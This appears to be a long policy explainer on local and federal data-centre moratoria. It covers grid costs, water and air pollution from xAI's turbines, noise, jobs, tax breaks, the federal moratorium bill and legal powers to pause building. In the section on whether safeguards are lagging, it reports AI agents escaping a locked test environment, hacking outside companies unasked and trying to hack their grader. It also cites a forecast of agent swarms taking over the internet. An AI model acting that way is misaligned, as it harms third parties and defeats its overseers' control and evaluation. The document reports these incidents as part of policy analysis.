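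- How long must the developer keep paying, compared with the time the utility needs to recover its investment? A ten-year contract for a line that customers pay off over 40 years leaves them exposed to most of the risk.
- Can the data centre cut its power use when demand peaks? If it can do so reliably, the utility needs less new capacity.

One town's decision to block a data centre would probably have little effect on bills across PJM. A 300 MW data centre is about 1.4% of the data-centre load in PJM's latest forecast. If it accounted for the same share of the $6.3 billion, stopping it would save PJM's 66 million residents about $1.30 each a year, or nothing if the developer built it elsewhere in PJM. Most of any local saving would come from the pause keeping the town's own utility from building an expensive line or substation.

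## Testing the claims about water, air, noise, jobs and tax revenue

Blocking one data centre has little effect on electricity bills across a region, but the centre's effects on the water supply, air, noise and public budget are mostly local. Campaigners and developers both quote figures for these effects that are accurate but easy to misread.

### Water over a year and on the hottest day

"Water use" can mean withdrawal, which is all the water a data centre takes from the supply, or consumption, which is the part that evaporates and does not return. A brief from the Pacific Institute, a water research group, found that a typical large data centre consumes 74% of the water it withdraws, compared with 5% to 15% for homes (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026, *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*).

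Engineers measure on-site water consumption in litres per kilowatt-hour of IT energy. The brief gives a US average of 0.36 litres in 2023 and an estimate of 1.8 litres for AI data centres. The table applies these figures to a site with 100 MW of IT power running all year. The peak-day and spare-capacity figures come from *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026).

| 100 MW site | Gallons |
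|---|---|
| Evaporated on site in a year | 83 million to 417 million |
| Evaporated on site on an average day | 230,000 to 1.1 million |
| Withdrawn on the hottest day, with evaporative cooling | 0.5 million to 2.5 million |
| Average spare daily capacity of a utility serving 10,000 to 50,000 people | 0.84 million |

The last two rows matter most to a small town because its pipes, pumps and treatment plants must meet demand on the hottest day, when residents also use the most water. The spare-capacity figure comes from a 2006 government survey, the latest available. In March 2026, Norwalk, Iowa, a city of about 15,000, had only 0.65 million gallons a day in reserve for large new users.

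The Virginia legislature's audit commission, JLARC, found that most data centres in the state used no more water than a large office building. Industry groups often cite this as if it were true of data centres in general, but many of Virginia's are small or use little water for cooling. The median facility in the Pacific Institute's sample of 65 withdrew 44 million gallons a year, about six times as much as a large US commercial building.

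A data centre that uses about as much water as an office building over a year can still need far more on a single day. One in Wisconsin, which *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) identifies as Microsoft's, has a projected average use of 23,000 gallons a day, or 8.4 million a year. The amount requested for its peak day was 700,000 gallons, 30 times that average. Water utilities usually plan for a peak day of 1.5 to 2.5 times the average.

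National totals are misleading in the same way, because a town cannot draw on another region's surplus. Han and colleagues project that, if data centres become no more efficient, they will account for a modest 0.6% to 1.1% of withdrawals from US public water systems in 2030, and 4% to 7% of consumption. But Newton County, Georgia, could not supply the 6 million gallons a day requested for one data centre.

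New water capacity costs $10 million to $40 million per million gallons a day, so a 100 MW site might need $5 million to $100 million of it. That is at most 4% of the price of the site's computers, but a small utility may be unable to afford it. If the developer pays, residents avoid the cost, but the capacity still takes time to build. A data centre in Indiana must wait until 2031 for its full allocation of 8 million gallons a day.

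Critics sometimes exaggerate a data centre's water use by adding the water used by the power plants that supply it. Studies estimate this at 2.4 to 12 times the on-site figure, or 200 million to 1 billion gallons a year for the 100 MW site at the lower rate of on-site use. The highest estimates include evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs, most of which would happen anyway. Most of this water is not drinking water, and it may come from another river basin, so its use matters to that basin but does not strain the town's pipes.

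Defenders of data centres make the opposite mistake when they compare a data centre's on-site water use with the water needed to produce a hamburger. The hamburger's total includes rain that fell on the cattle's feed, and Han and colleagues estimate that less than 2% of that total comes from public water systems.

### Cooling with less water takes more electricity

Developers can avoid most on-site water use with dry cooling, which uses outside air to remove heat, as a car radiator does. ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) argues that new cooling technology makes most of this water use avoidable. ITIF is a think tank whose funders include technology companies, but its engineering argument is sound. Dry cooling does use more electricity. One operator's mainly dry-cooled site in Nevada used 6.4% to 10.2% more energy over a year than its evaporatively cooled one. For the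 100 MW site, that would be about 60 to 100 extra gigawatt-hours a year.

Generating that electricity at a modern gas plant with cooling towers would evaporate roughly 12 million to 20 million gallons of water, far less than the 83 million saved on site. At the national average rate for power generation, which includes evaporation from reservoirs, the figure would be about 75 million to 120 million gallons, and the saving could disappear. Dry cooling therefore reliably protects the town's water supply but may not reduce total water consumption. It also adds most to electricity demand on hot afternoons, when the grid is under most strain.

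A data centre with closed-loop cooling can use a lot of water. The same water circulates past the chips, but the building may evaporate other water outside to get rid of the heat. The Indiana data centre has a closed loop and still needs 8 million gallons a day.

The most useful figure to ask for is the maximum daily withdrawal, written into the contract, to compare with the utility's uncommitted capacity. Recycled wastewater can also help. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI, now part of SpaceX, was spending $80 million on a water recycling plant in Memphis.

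### Diesel generators and gas turbines

Nearly every large data centre has diesel generators for power cuts. According to the Rockefeller Institute of Government, a 635 MW data centre proposed near Massena, New York, would have 316 of them, or about one for every 2 MW. The number of generators is a poor measure of pollution unless we also know how many hours they run.

The main pollutants are nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help to form ozone and fine particles. US rules let ordinary backup engines of this size emit up to about 6.4 grams of NOx and unburnt fuel per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, generators supplying 100 MW for 50 hours a year would emit about 32 tonnes. JLARC found that Virginia's data-centre generators emitted a small fraction of what their permits allowed. The risk is higher if operators run generators to relieve the grid in a heatwave, when ozone is already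 high.

Gas turbines that power a data centre all year are a bigger concern. Without the best controls, they emit about 0.46 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour. That is far less than the diesels emit, but turbines running constantly at 100 MW would emit about 400 tonnes a year. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which uses ammonia and a catalyst to clean the exhaust, cuts this by about 90%.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

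xAI provides the best-documented case. It opened its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, in 2024 and powered it with gas turbines that had no air permits. In August 2024, local groups complained to the county health department about nearly 20 of them, in a *Letter from Memphis coalition to SCHD re* (2024). The number eventually reached as many as 35, according to Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*. In July 2025 the county issued a permit for 15 turbines with SCR, and the civil rights organisation NAACP appealed.

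For its second data centre, Colossus 2, xAI put turbines just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The state regulator exempted them from permits because they sat on trailers and would each stay less than 12 months. By July 2026 there were 69, with a combined capacity of about 1,775 MW, and only 14 had selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which cuts nitrogen oxide emissions.

Two research teams measured the effect by satellite. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, found that nitrogen dioxide in the air column near the site rose by about half between April and July 2026. This was the most unusual increase at any of 656 US urban locations since 2020. About 116,000 people live in the pollution hotspot, two thirds of them in Tennessee and 76% Black.

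The two estimates of the turbines' emissions differ fourfold. Qiang and colleagues estimated 216 kg of NOx an hour from the turbine models and how much they ran. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, calculated 870 kg an hour from satellite images of the plume, after calibrating their method on power plants with monitored chimneys. The periods differ slightly, but not enough to explain the gap. Gas deliveries to the site support the lower estimate, because burning that much gas would emit 181 to 309 kg an hour at the rates found in tests of similar turbines. The higher estimate would require exhaust about three times dirtier than that, or more, which is possible but unproven. Continuous monitors on the exhaust stacks would show how much the turbines emit, but Mississippi did not require them for the temporary turbines.

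Both estimates far exceed the 47 kg an hour expected from the permanent plant that Mississippi has permitted at the site. Using the lower one, Qiang and colleagues estimate that the fleet causes about four premature deaths a year, more than 80% of them outside Mississippi. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, the higher estimate implies about 18. Neither death estimate includes harm from ozone or from soot in the exhaust.

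Some evidence also supports the company. According to the Memphis Flyer, the company said the health department had found that its permitted Memphis turbines would not contribute to a breach of federal air standards. City air tests near that site found no dangerous pollution, though critics questioned the method. The satellites measure gas in the whole column of air, so they cannot show whether the air that residents breathe broke a legal limit. But the nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor to Southaven is 25 km away, outside the hotspot, so the lack of a recorded breach there is weak evidence that Southaven's air stayed within the limit.

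The NAACP sued over the Southaven turbines in April 2026. The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that closing the plant would threaten AI innovation and national security. The court refused in October. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss and ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The case continues, and xAI could face penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

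The company has agreed with the state to remove all 69 turbines by 2027. Under the current deadlines, the turbines with SCR lose their authorisation first, at the end of 2026, while most of the others may stay until dates between March and July 2027.

On-site gas power can be cleaner than it is at Southaven. Qiang and colleagues estimate that fitting SCR to every turbine would prevent 88% of the deaths. A turbine with SCR emits less NOx per megawatt-hour than the power plants that would otherwise meet the extra demand on the regional grid. Officials judging a proposal should therefore ask for the NOx limit per megawatt-hour, continuous monitoring, and the same limits for "temporary" equipment.

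### Noise and land

Noise limits usually use dBA, a decibel scale weighted to match human hearing. Suppose one rooftop cooling unit produces 75 dBA at 10 metres. At 500 metres, distance alone reduces that to 41 dBA, which is quiet. Forty units would produce 57 dBA at 500 metres, too loud for a bedroom with an open window, and the sound would not fall to 45 dBA until about 2 km away. Walls, trees and the ground reduce the noise further, but a developer who quotes the figure for a single machine understates the noise from the whole site.

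The scale also gives little weight to low-pitched hum, which passes through walls easily. A 100-hertz hum of 64 decibels registers as only 45 dBA. A useful noise study covers all the equipment running at night, reports low frequencies separately (often as dBC), and predicts the level at the nearest home. The town should measure again after the data centre opens.

Noise complaints are also prominent in Southaven. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, says the turbines are half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that a $7 million sound wall does little to muffle them. Residents have filed a separate class action over lost sleep and lower property values. Turbines are louder than ordinary cooling equipment, so Southaven is a poor guide to the noise from a data centre that runs on grid power.

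Fairfax County, Virginia, adopted rules in 2024 that require noise studies and require new data centres to be at least 200 feet from homes' property lines, with outdoor equipment generally 500 feet away. By the arithmetic above, 500 feet is not enough for a large site unless it has quieter fans or barriers.

The data centre proposed in Lysander, New York, would take up 40 acres per 100 MW. A solar farm producing as much energy as a 100 MW data centre uses would need more than 2,000 acres. Where a data centre is built therefore matters more than how much land it takes up. Several New York proposals would reuse industrial sites, which spares farmland but may disturb contaminated soil. More than two thirds of planned US data centres are in rural areas, compared with 13% of existing ones.

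### Jobs during construction and afterwards

Estimates of permanent jobs per megawatt differ more than tenfold. JLARC, which the state of Virginia funds, found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data centre employs about 50 people. If it houses 50 MW, that is about one job per megawatt. The developer of a 200 MW project in Ilion, New York, promises more than 274 permanent jobs, or 1.4 per megawatt, but that total covers a whole development with housing and shops. A Brazilian study by the consultancy FGV Projetos estimated 1,860 permanent jobs from a 100 MW site, or 19 per megawatt. Norgás and the data-centre company Scala commissioned that study, according to *Data Centers* (2026).

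Much of the difference comes from what the studies count. The Brazilian figure comes from an input–output model, which estimates how spending in one industry creates work in others. Such models add suppliers' jobs and often the jobs supported by workers' household spending. They don't subtract the jobs that the same workers, land or public money would have supported elsewhere. PwC used this approach for the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, to get from about 600,000 direct US jobs to a total of 4.7 million. The larger number is a legitimate measure of connected activity, but it can't be used to predict how many people in a town will get jobs.

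Critics who quote only the permanent jobs also leave out construction work. A thousand builders working for 18 months do as much work as 50 permanent employees do in 30 years. Mark McManus, who leads a plumbers' and pipefitters' union, said New York's pause "kills good-paying union jobs", according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. Whether local people get those jobs depends on the area's workforce, since specialist crews often travel between sites.

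Studies of actual employment don't rely on the models' assumptions. Private employment rose 3.5% to 5% over five to six years in counties that received their first large data centre, according to research reviewed in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026). That would be 700 to 1,000 jobs in a county with 20,000 private-sector jobs, far more than one data centre employs. Some of the gain may come from further data centres or from growth that would have happened anyway. The benefits depend heavily on how dense the local economy is, so a remote county is likely to gain less.

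### Tax receipts and tax exemptions

Loudoun County, Virginia, has the world's largest cluster of data centres. The county reports that they brought in close to $900 million in its 2025 financial year, nearly two fifths of its general fund revenue. Most of the money came from an annual tax on the computers of $4.15 per $100 of assessed value.

Loudoun County would collect about $32 million a year from a 100 MW site with $2.56 billion of AI hardware, if it values ageing computers at 30% of their purchase price on average. But Virginia exempts qualifying data centres from sales tax, which is 6% in Loudoun. The exemption on that hardware is worth $154 million, or $31 million a year if the chips last five years. The county therefore gains about as much as the exemption gives up, though most of the lost revenue would have gone to the state.

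The comparison assumes that the company would have come without the exemption, but JLARC estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment would not have. In its 2024 report it put the exemption's cost at $928 million in the 2023 financial year and calculated that the state recovered 48 cents in revenue for each dollar it gave up. So the exemption supports growth but does not pay for itself. Good Jobs First, a foundation-funded group that criticises business subsidies, found that Texas had raised its own cost estimate from $130 million to $1 billion a year in less than two years. The group takes its figures from state budgets, but the full amount is lost revenue only if the data centres would have been built there anyway.

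Other places cannot assume they will match Loudoun's receipts. New York does not tax business equipment, so a town there can tax only land and buildings, and developers often negotiate reductions. Officials should ask for the net revenue to each level of government in each year, including the years when the computers have lost most of their value.

### What local rules can fix

Design and location largely determine four of the harms, and the table gives the requirement that deals with each.

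| Harm | Requirement that removes most of it |
|---|---|
| Strain on the town's water supply | A cap on peak-day withdrawal, dry cooling or recycled water |
| Pollution from on-site turbines | SCR and continuous monitoring |
| Pollution from backup diesels | Cleaner engines and a limit on hours |
| Noise | Quieter equipment, distance and a night-time limit |

Other effects grow with the total amount of computing. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US data centres used 192 TWh of electricity in 2024 and will use 649 TWh in 2030. If power plants as clean as those now meeting extra demand around Southaven generated the difference, they would emit about 80,000 tonnes of NOx a year, roughly 40 times the lower estimate for xAI's turbines. Power-plant water use and carbon emissions would grow too. No town can prevent these increases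 by setting conditions on a data centre, because the power plants may be hundreds of miles away. The increases depend on how cleanly the grid expands and how much computing companies build.

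## Judging a construction pause as a way to slow AI

Some supporters of a pause mainly want to slow AI. They argue that more computing power gives developers stronger AI sooner, and that methods for keeping AI safe are falling behind. Because data centres are large and easy to count, they say, a government can halt construction to gain time to write laws and improve safeguards. Most of this argument is sound, but a halt might gain less time than supporters expect.

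### How much time a halt could gain

AI developers use computing power to train models, test new designs and, increasingly, run AI agents that do research. Anthropic disclosed in June that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A chip shortage would therefore also reduce how much programming AI could do for developers.

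Even if a pause stopped computing power from growing, AI could still advance through better methods. Suppose, for illustration, that each year developers triple their computing power and find methods that need a third as much of it for the same result. Their effective computing power then grows ninefold a year. If only the methods kept improving, it would still triple each year, and a model that would have taken two years would take four. Methods would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers need chips to test them. If they improved half as fast, the model would take eight years.

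In the same example, a one-year halt sets developers back only six to nine months. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, whose author wants a treaty against superintelligence, also predicts that a year's freeze would delay the most advanced AI by months. Existing data centres would keep running, and companies would spend the money they would have spent on new ones on using them better.

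A building halt also doesn't control how companies use the chips they already have. A company that uses 30% of its chips for research and 70% for customers could double its research computing by serving fewer customers. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that limits on computing in general are easy to measure and agree on but fairly easy to game.

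How soon a halt slows the growth of computing capacity depends on whether it covers projects already under way. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. If a government stopped only new permits, projects already under way would keep adding capacity for most of that time.

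### Whether safeguards are lagging

Much of the evidence comes from the AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the agents had attacked targets without being asked and had tried to hack the system that graded them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

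That forecast is one executive's judgement, and such warnings also advertise how powerful a company's products are. But VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. These employees know the systems well, and their employers make money by releasing them, so their view deserves weight.

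Extra time helps only if people use it well. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to show how dangerous AI might behave. He now believes that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

### What the federal bill would do

Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill on 25 March 2026 as a "reasonable pause" in AI development, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Under the U.S. Senate version of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a site counts as an AI data centre if it meets either of two tests:

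- Its owner or operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define.
- It can draw more than 20 MW and has either liquid cooling or racks that can receive 20 kW or more.

The first test has no power threshold, so it could cover small sites. The second could cover supercomputers that do no AI work, because the largest of them use liquid cooling and draw more than 20 MW.

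The bill would stop new construction, work already under way, and upgrades to existing sites, but it doesn't define an upgrade. If replacing old processors with faster ones did not count, owners could multiply their computing power inside existing buildings, and the halt would be much less effective. The energy secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fines.

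Congress would have to pass laws that ensure three things before building could resume:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release.
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent job losses.
- New AI data centres don't raise consumers' bills or harm the environment, receive no government subsidies, create union jobs, and go ahead only if the affected communities can approve or reject them.

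One of those laws would also have to end the halt expressly. The conditions would be very hard to meet. In the PJM region, for example, nobody could easily guarantee that a new data centre would leave electricity bills unchanged. But a later Congress could repeal the Act without meeting the conditions, so they would be politically important but not legally binding.

The bill would also ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. At present that would probably mean every country. Chipmakers would then be unable to sell to new American data centres or to foreign ones, so the bill is much more drastic than a building pause alone.

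Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on 24 June with nine co-sponsors (Ocasio-Cortez's office, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026), all Democrats (Broadband Breakfast, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged the legislation unlikely to advance in either chamber. Neither chamber has passed it. If it is not enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

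### The case for the bill

The bill's supporters fear that people will lose control of AI. The bill's findings cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. If that is even roughly right, a delay of several months would be very valuable, provided that governments and researchers use the time to reduce the risk.

Supporters also want to protect jobs. The bill quotes Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. A construction pause is better suited to protecting jobs than to preventing dangerous training, because AI needs chips for every task it takes over from a worker. But the pause would immediately put construction workers out of work.

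The third argument is about bargaining power. AI companies can now keep building while Congress debates, so delay costs them nothing. Under a halt, every month without a law would cost them money, which would give them a reason to accept one. Recent events lend this some support. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the heads of the largest AI companies endorsed a slower pace on 12 September, but there were still no new laws by early December, according to VandeHei and Allen. However, the companies might instead lobby to repeal the halt.

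Some on the left doubt that a halt would lead to good laws. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centres a tempting shortcut and argues that the real task is democratic oversight of how AI develops. The sponsors can answer that their bill makes federal review a condition of building, but that review would cover only products "before those products are released". A company could still use an unreleased model to build a stronger one, the process that worries Amodei most.

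### Objections and replies

Opponents say that a halt in the United States would let China catch up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to copy and fewer advances to steal. This is probably partly true, but China also has its own researchers and chips.

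The length of the halt therefore matters. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei himself thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. A one-year halt would use up part of that lead, and an open-ended one could use up all of it unless China slowed down too. The bill's conditions make an open-ended halt more likely.

American companies could also move their computing abroad. The bill's export ban is meant to prevent this, and would do more than the building halt to stop it. It would not affect existing data centres abroad, where American companies could rent space. Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips, so the ban's effect would depend heavily on how widely the Commerce Department applied US rules to chips made outside the United States. The ban would also give other countries a strong reason to develop their own chips.

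A construction pause would treat a data centre for hospital records software or drug research that uses AI the same as one for training the most powerful models. Because companies could move existing chips from customers to research, ordinary users might face shortages and higher prices before dangerous research slowed at all. This is a serious weakness if the aim is safety, but a less serious one if the aim is to protect jobs.

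Finally, a rush of building after the halt could bring a sudden jump in AI's abilities. The time needed for construction would make the jump less sudden, but companies could buy land, order turbines and store chips during the halt. Afterwards, they could quickly convert existing factories into data centres, as SpaceX did for Colossus. The export ban would reduce the risk, since chipmakers with few customers would make fewer chips. A limit on how much companies could build each year after the halt would reduce it further, but the bill doesn't include one.

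*Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* adds the political objection that a ban could make later safety laws harder to pass. Most opposition to data centres concerns water and energy, so people could come to see AI safety as a partisan environmental cause. The author would prefer that the bill make a pause seem worth discussing but not pass. The objection is speculative, and a campaign that brings together people with different worries could equally increase support for safety laws.

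### Narrower ways to slow AI

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI. It did not ask the government to slow AI yet. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei, and Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports more than 1,200 a day later. OpenAI endorsed the letter but said that pacing might be needed "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

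The companies want government help because any company that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals. In November, Amodei proposed laws requiring all of them to have risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators working inside each company. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases.

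A wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen each development cycle by a third to a half if a company produced a new generation of models every six months and could do no useful work while waiting. The real slowdown would be smaller, because older models could keep helping. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which would add about 8% to a six-month cycle, and has delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

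The AI Futures Project suggests stronger limits. One option would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Another would allow only models trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.

Rules limiting research would target the work that supporters of a slowdown fear, whereas a construction pause might shift more chips to that work. But such rules are much harder to enforce. An official can check a building site from the road, while enforcing a limit on research requires auditors who can see a company's records and judge which work counts as research. Leicht warns that if governments have not prepared these rules before the next alarming incident, they will probably take blunter measures, such as shutting down a company.

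### Who gains from which rule

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that large AI companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but that the rules would not work for the many small, customised models businesses use.

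This objection to audits and risk assessments is fair if they apply to everyone. It is weaker if the law covers only companies with the most powerful models, as Amodei's term "frontier AI legislation" suggests. A wait before using new models would also hurt the leading companies most. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for the harm they cause, which a company seeking protection from regulation would not usually request.

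Both men have a commercial interest in the debate. Sacks co-founded a venture capital firm, and such firms invest in the start-ups he says the rules would hurt. Amodei's company needs more data centres, so he has good reason to prefer rules on training to a halt on building. OpenAI and Google, whose leaders also support some form of limit, have the same interest in continuing to build. Amodei's plan doesn't appear to have worried investors, since Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day the plan came out.

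### Chips in orbit and abroad

The federal bill would almost certainly not stop anyone from putting AI chips in orbit. The U.S. Senate text defines an AI data centre as buildings, equipment and "other stationary items" on a single site or connected sites. Satellites don't fit that definition because they travel at more than 7 km per second and have no site. The export ban covers shipments to countries, so it would apply to chips bound for orbit only if a company first sent them to a foreign launch site.

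The table shows which chips each kind of rule could cover.

| Rule | New chips on US soil | Chips a US company uses abroad | Chips on a US company's satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill's building halt | Yes, if they need a new or upgraded site | No | Almost certainly not |
| The bill's export ban | No | New shipments to countries without similar laws | Only if launched from such a country |
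| Limits on how developers train or use AI | Yes | Yes, if the law says so | Yes, if the law says so |

This gap would matter little at first, because Starship could carry little computing to orbit in the next few years. If the halt lasted into the 2030s, it would favour SpaceX over AI companies without their own rockets.

Congress could close the gap by adding spacecraft to the definition and counting the combined power of all a company's satellites. The government could then refuse launch or radio licences to operators that broke the rule. Limits on developers would not need to mention orbit if they covered a company's computing wherever it was. Congress would have to say clearly that these limits applied outside the country, because US courts otherwise presume that a law applies only within it.

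No American rule of this kind could bind a foreign developer that uses its own chips, which would take an agreement between governments. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Governments could check a limit on data centres partly from satellite photographs and count large computing satellites with telescopes and radar. To check a limit on training, they would need inspectors inside one another's AI companies.

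## Deciding who can order a moratorium and on what terms

Congress had not passed a national moratorium by December 2026, so the pauses in force came from one state, New York, and from counties, cities and towns. Each government can withhold only the approvals it controls, so whether a pause stops a project depends on who ordered it and which permits the project still needs.

### What each body can stop

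| Who acts | What it can withhold | What usually escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Town, city or county | Rezoning, site plans and building permits | Sites across the boundary |
| State environmental agency | Permits for air pollution, water use and wastewater | Projects that need no such permit |
| State legislature | Any state or local approval | Projects in other states |
| Utility or its regulator | A connection to the grid | Sites that generate their own power |
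| Voters | Whatever state or city law lets them put on the ballot | Decisions the law reserves for officials |
| Congress | Construction anywhere in the country | Data centres abroad |

Towns have the most direct power because they control zoning, the rules on what owners may build on each piece of land. A town can suspend approvals for one kind of building while it writes rules for it, provided the state has given it that power. In *Moratorium Nation*, a survey of the law in all 50 states, Bommarito (2026) counts at least 18 whose statutes expressly allow local moratoria, often with strict limits. In California, a council needs a four-fifths vote, and the first pause lasts only 45 days, though extensions can bring it to two years. In most other states, towns rely on their general powers, and judges decide case by case whether a pause was reasonable. Bommarito prepared this working paper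 with AI tools, so officials should check its details with a lawyer.

Some states leave towns little or no power to pause building. The highest courts of Pennsylvania and Virginia have ruled that local governments there cannot impose development moratoria. Loudoun County, Virginia, therefore changed its zoning to require special approval for each new data centre. The change took more than a year. In 2025 West Virginia barred its counties and cities from regulating certified data centres, including their noise, but did not set state noise or water standards instead.

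A utility can also stop a project by refusing to connect it. AEP Ohio refused new connections for very large customers from 2023 to 2025, then resumed on revised terms. Utilities normally must serve anyone who asks, so regulators usually have to approve such limits. A developer can avoid the limits by installing its own gas turbines, but will then probably need an air permit from the state.

Voters can sometimes overrule officials, but courts decide which questions they may vote on. In Independence, Missouri, residents tried to force a vote on tax incentives for a data centre, but a judge ruled on 25 March 2026 that the ordinance was not open to a referendum, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. A residents' group sued to have the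 signatures accepted, and a company linked to the developer sued because the clerk had refused to let the petition's sponsors withdraw it.

A petition can also remove the rules that a pause was meant to produce. In Mason, Michigan, residents who thought a new data-centre ordinance was too weak gathered 700 signatures for a referendum against it. In March 2026 the council repealed the ordinance instead of holding the vote.

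### Approved projects and compensation claims

The Fifth Amendment requires governments to pay for private property they take, and a regulation can count as a taking if it goes far enough. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the US Supreme Court considered two moratoria that had stopped building near Lake Tahoe for 32 months in all. It ruled that a temporary halt is not automatically a taking. Courts weigh the owner's loss, how far the owner reasonably relied on the old rules when investing, and the nature of the government's action. Owners seldom win under this test. But the Court said that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", and it noted that the Tahoe planners had worked diligently.

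If an owner did win, the town would usually owe the lost rental value of the land, not the profits of the planned data centre. Assuming a yearly rent of 8% of the land's value, a one-year pause on land worth $20 million would cost the town $1.6 million, which could be a large sum for a town but is a small one for a data-centre developer.

Developers have a stronger claim if their right to build has vested, meaning that a later change in the rules cannot remove it. States differ on when a right vests. In New York, an owner generally needs a valid permit and must have done substantial building and spending under it. In Georgia, Bommarito warns, filing a permit application before the pause may be enough. A Georgia county that freezes pending applications therefore takes a greater legal risk than a New York town that does the same.

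A county also risks a claim of unequal treatment if it approves one data centre on ordinary terms and then adopts a moratorium as soon as a second company applies. A pause that covers every similar project is easier to defend.

New York's Executive Order 62, which paused state permits for the largest data centres, also raises a question about the governor's powers. Thompson Hine, a law firm that advises developers, called legal challenges likely in *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), though nobody had sued by July. The legislature had passed a different moratorium the month before the order, so a challenger could argue that the governor had replaced its policy with her own. The state could answer that its environmental department already has discretion over these permits and is waiting for a review before using it.

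The order could also conflict with federal law if it lasts long enough. Under the Clean Air Act, state agencies must decide within a year on complete applications for major new pollution sources in areas that meet air standards. This deadline matters mainly for data centres with their own gas plants.

No court appears to have ruled on whether a data-centre pause adopted in 2026 is valid, so lawyers base their advice on older cases about housing, sewers and billboards.

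### Federal resistance

President Trump opposes local pauses but has little direct power over them. His Executive Order 14318, issued in July 2025, directs federal agencies to speed up reviews and permits for data-centre projects that add more than 100 MW of load. It binds only federal agencies, so it cannot cancel a town's zoning decision. It also directs them to offer sites for data centres on federal land, where local zoning has much less force.

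On 3 December 2026 Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which streamlines federal permits for infrastructure. Hunter points out that data centres typically need no federal permit, so states and towns will still make most decisions about them. The act should matter more for the power plants that supply data centres. If it speeds up plant construction, it could weaken the argument that electricity shortages justify a pause.

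The administration has also used public pressure. Trump wrote on 31 August that communities opposing data centres would "end up being backwards and poor". He has warned states against regulating AI, according to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026).

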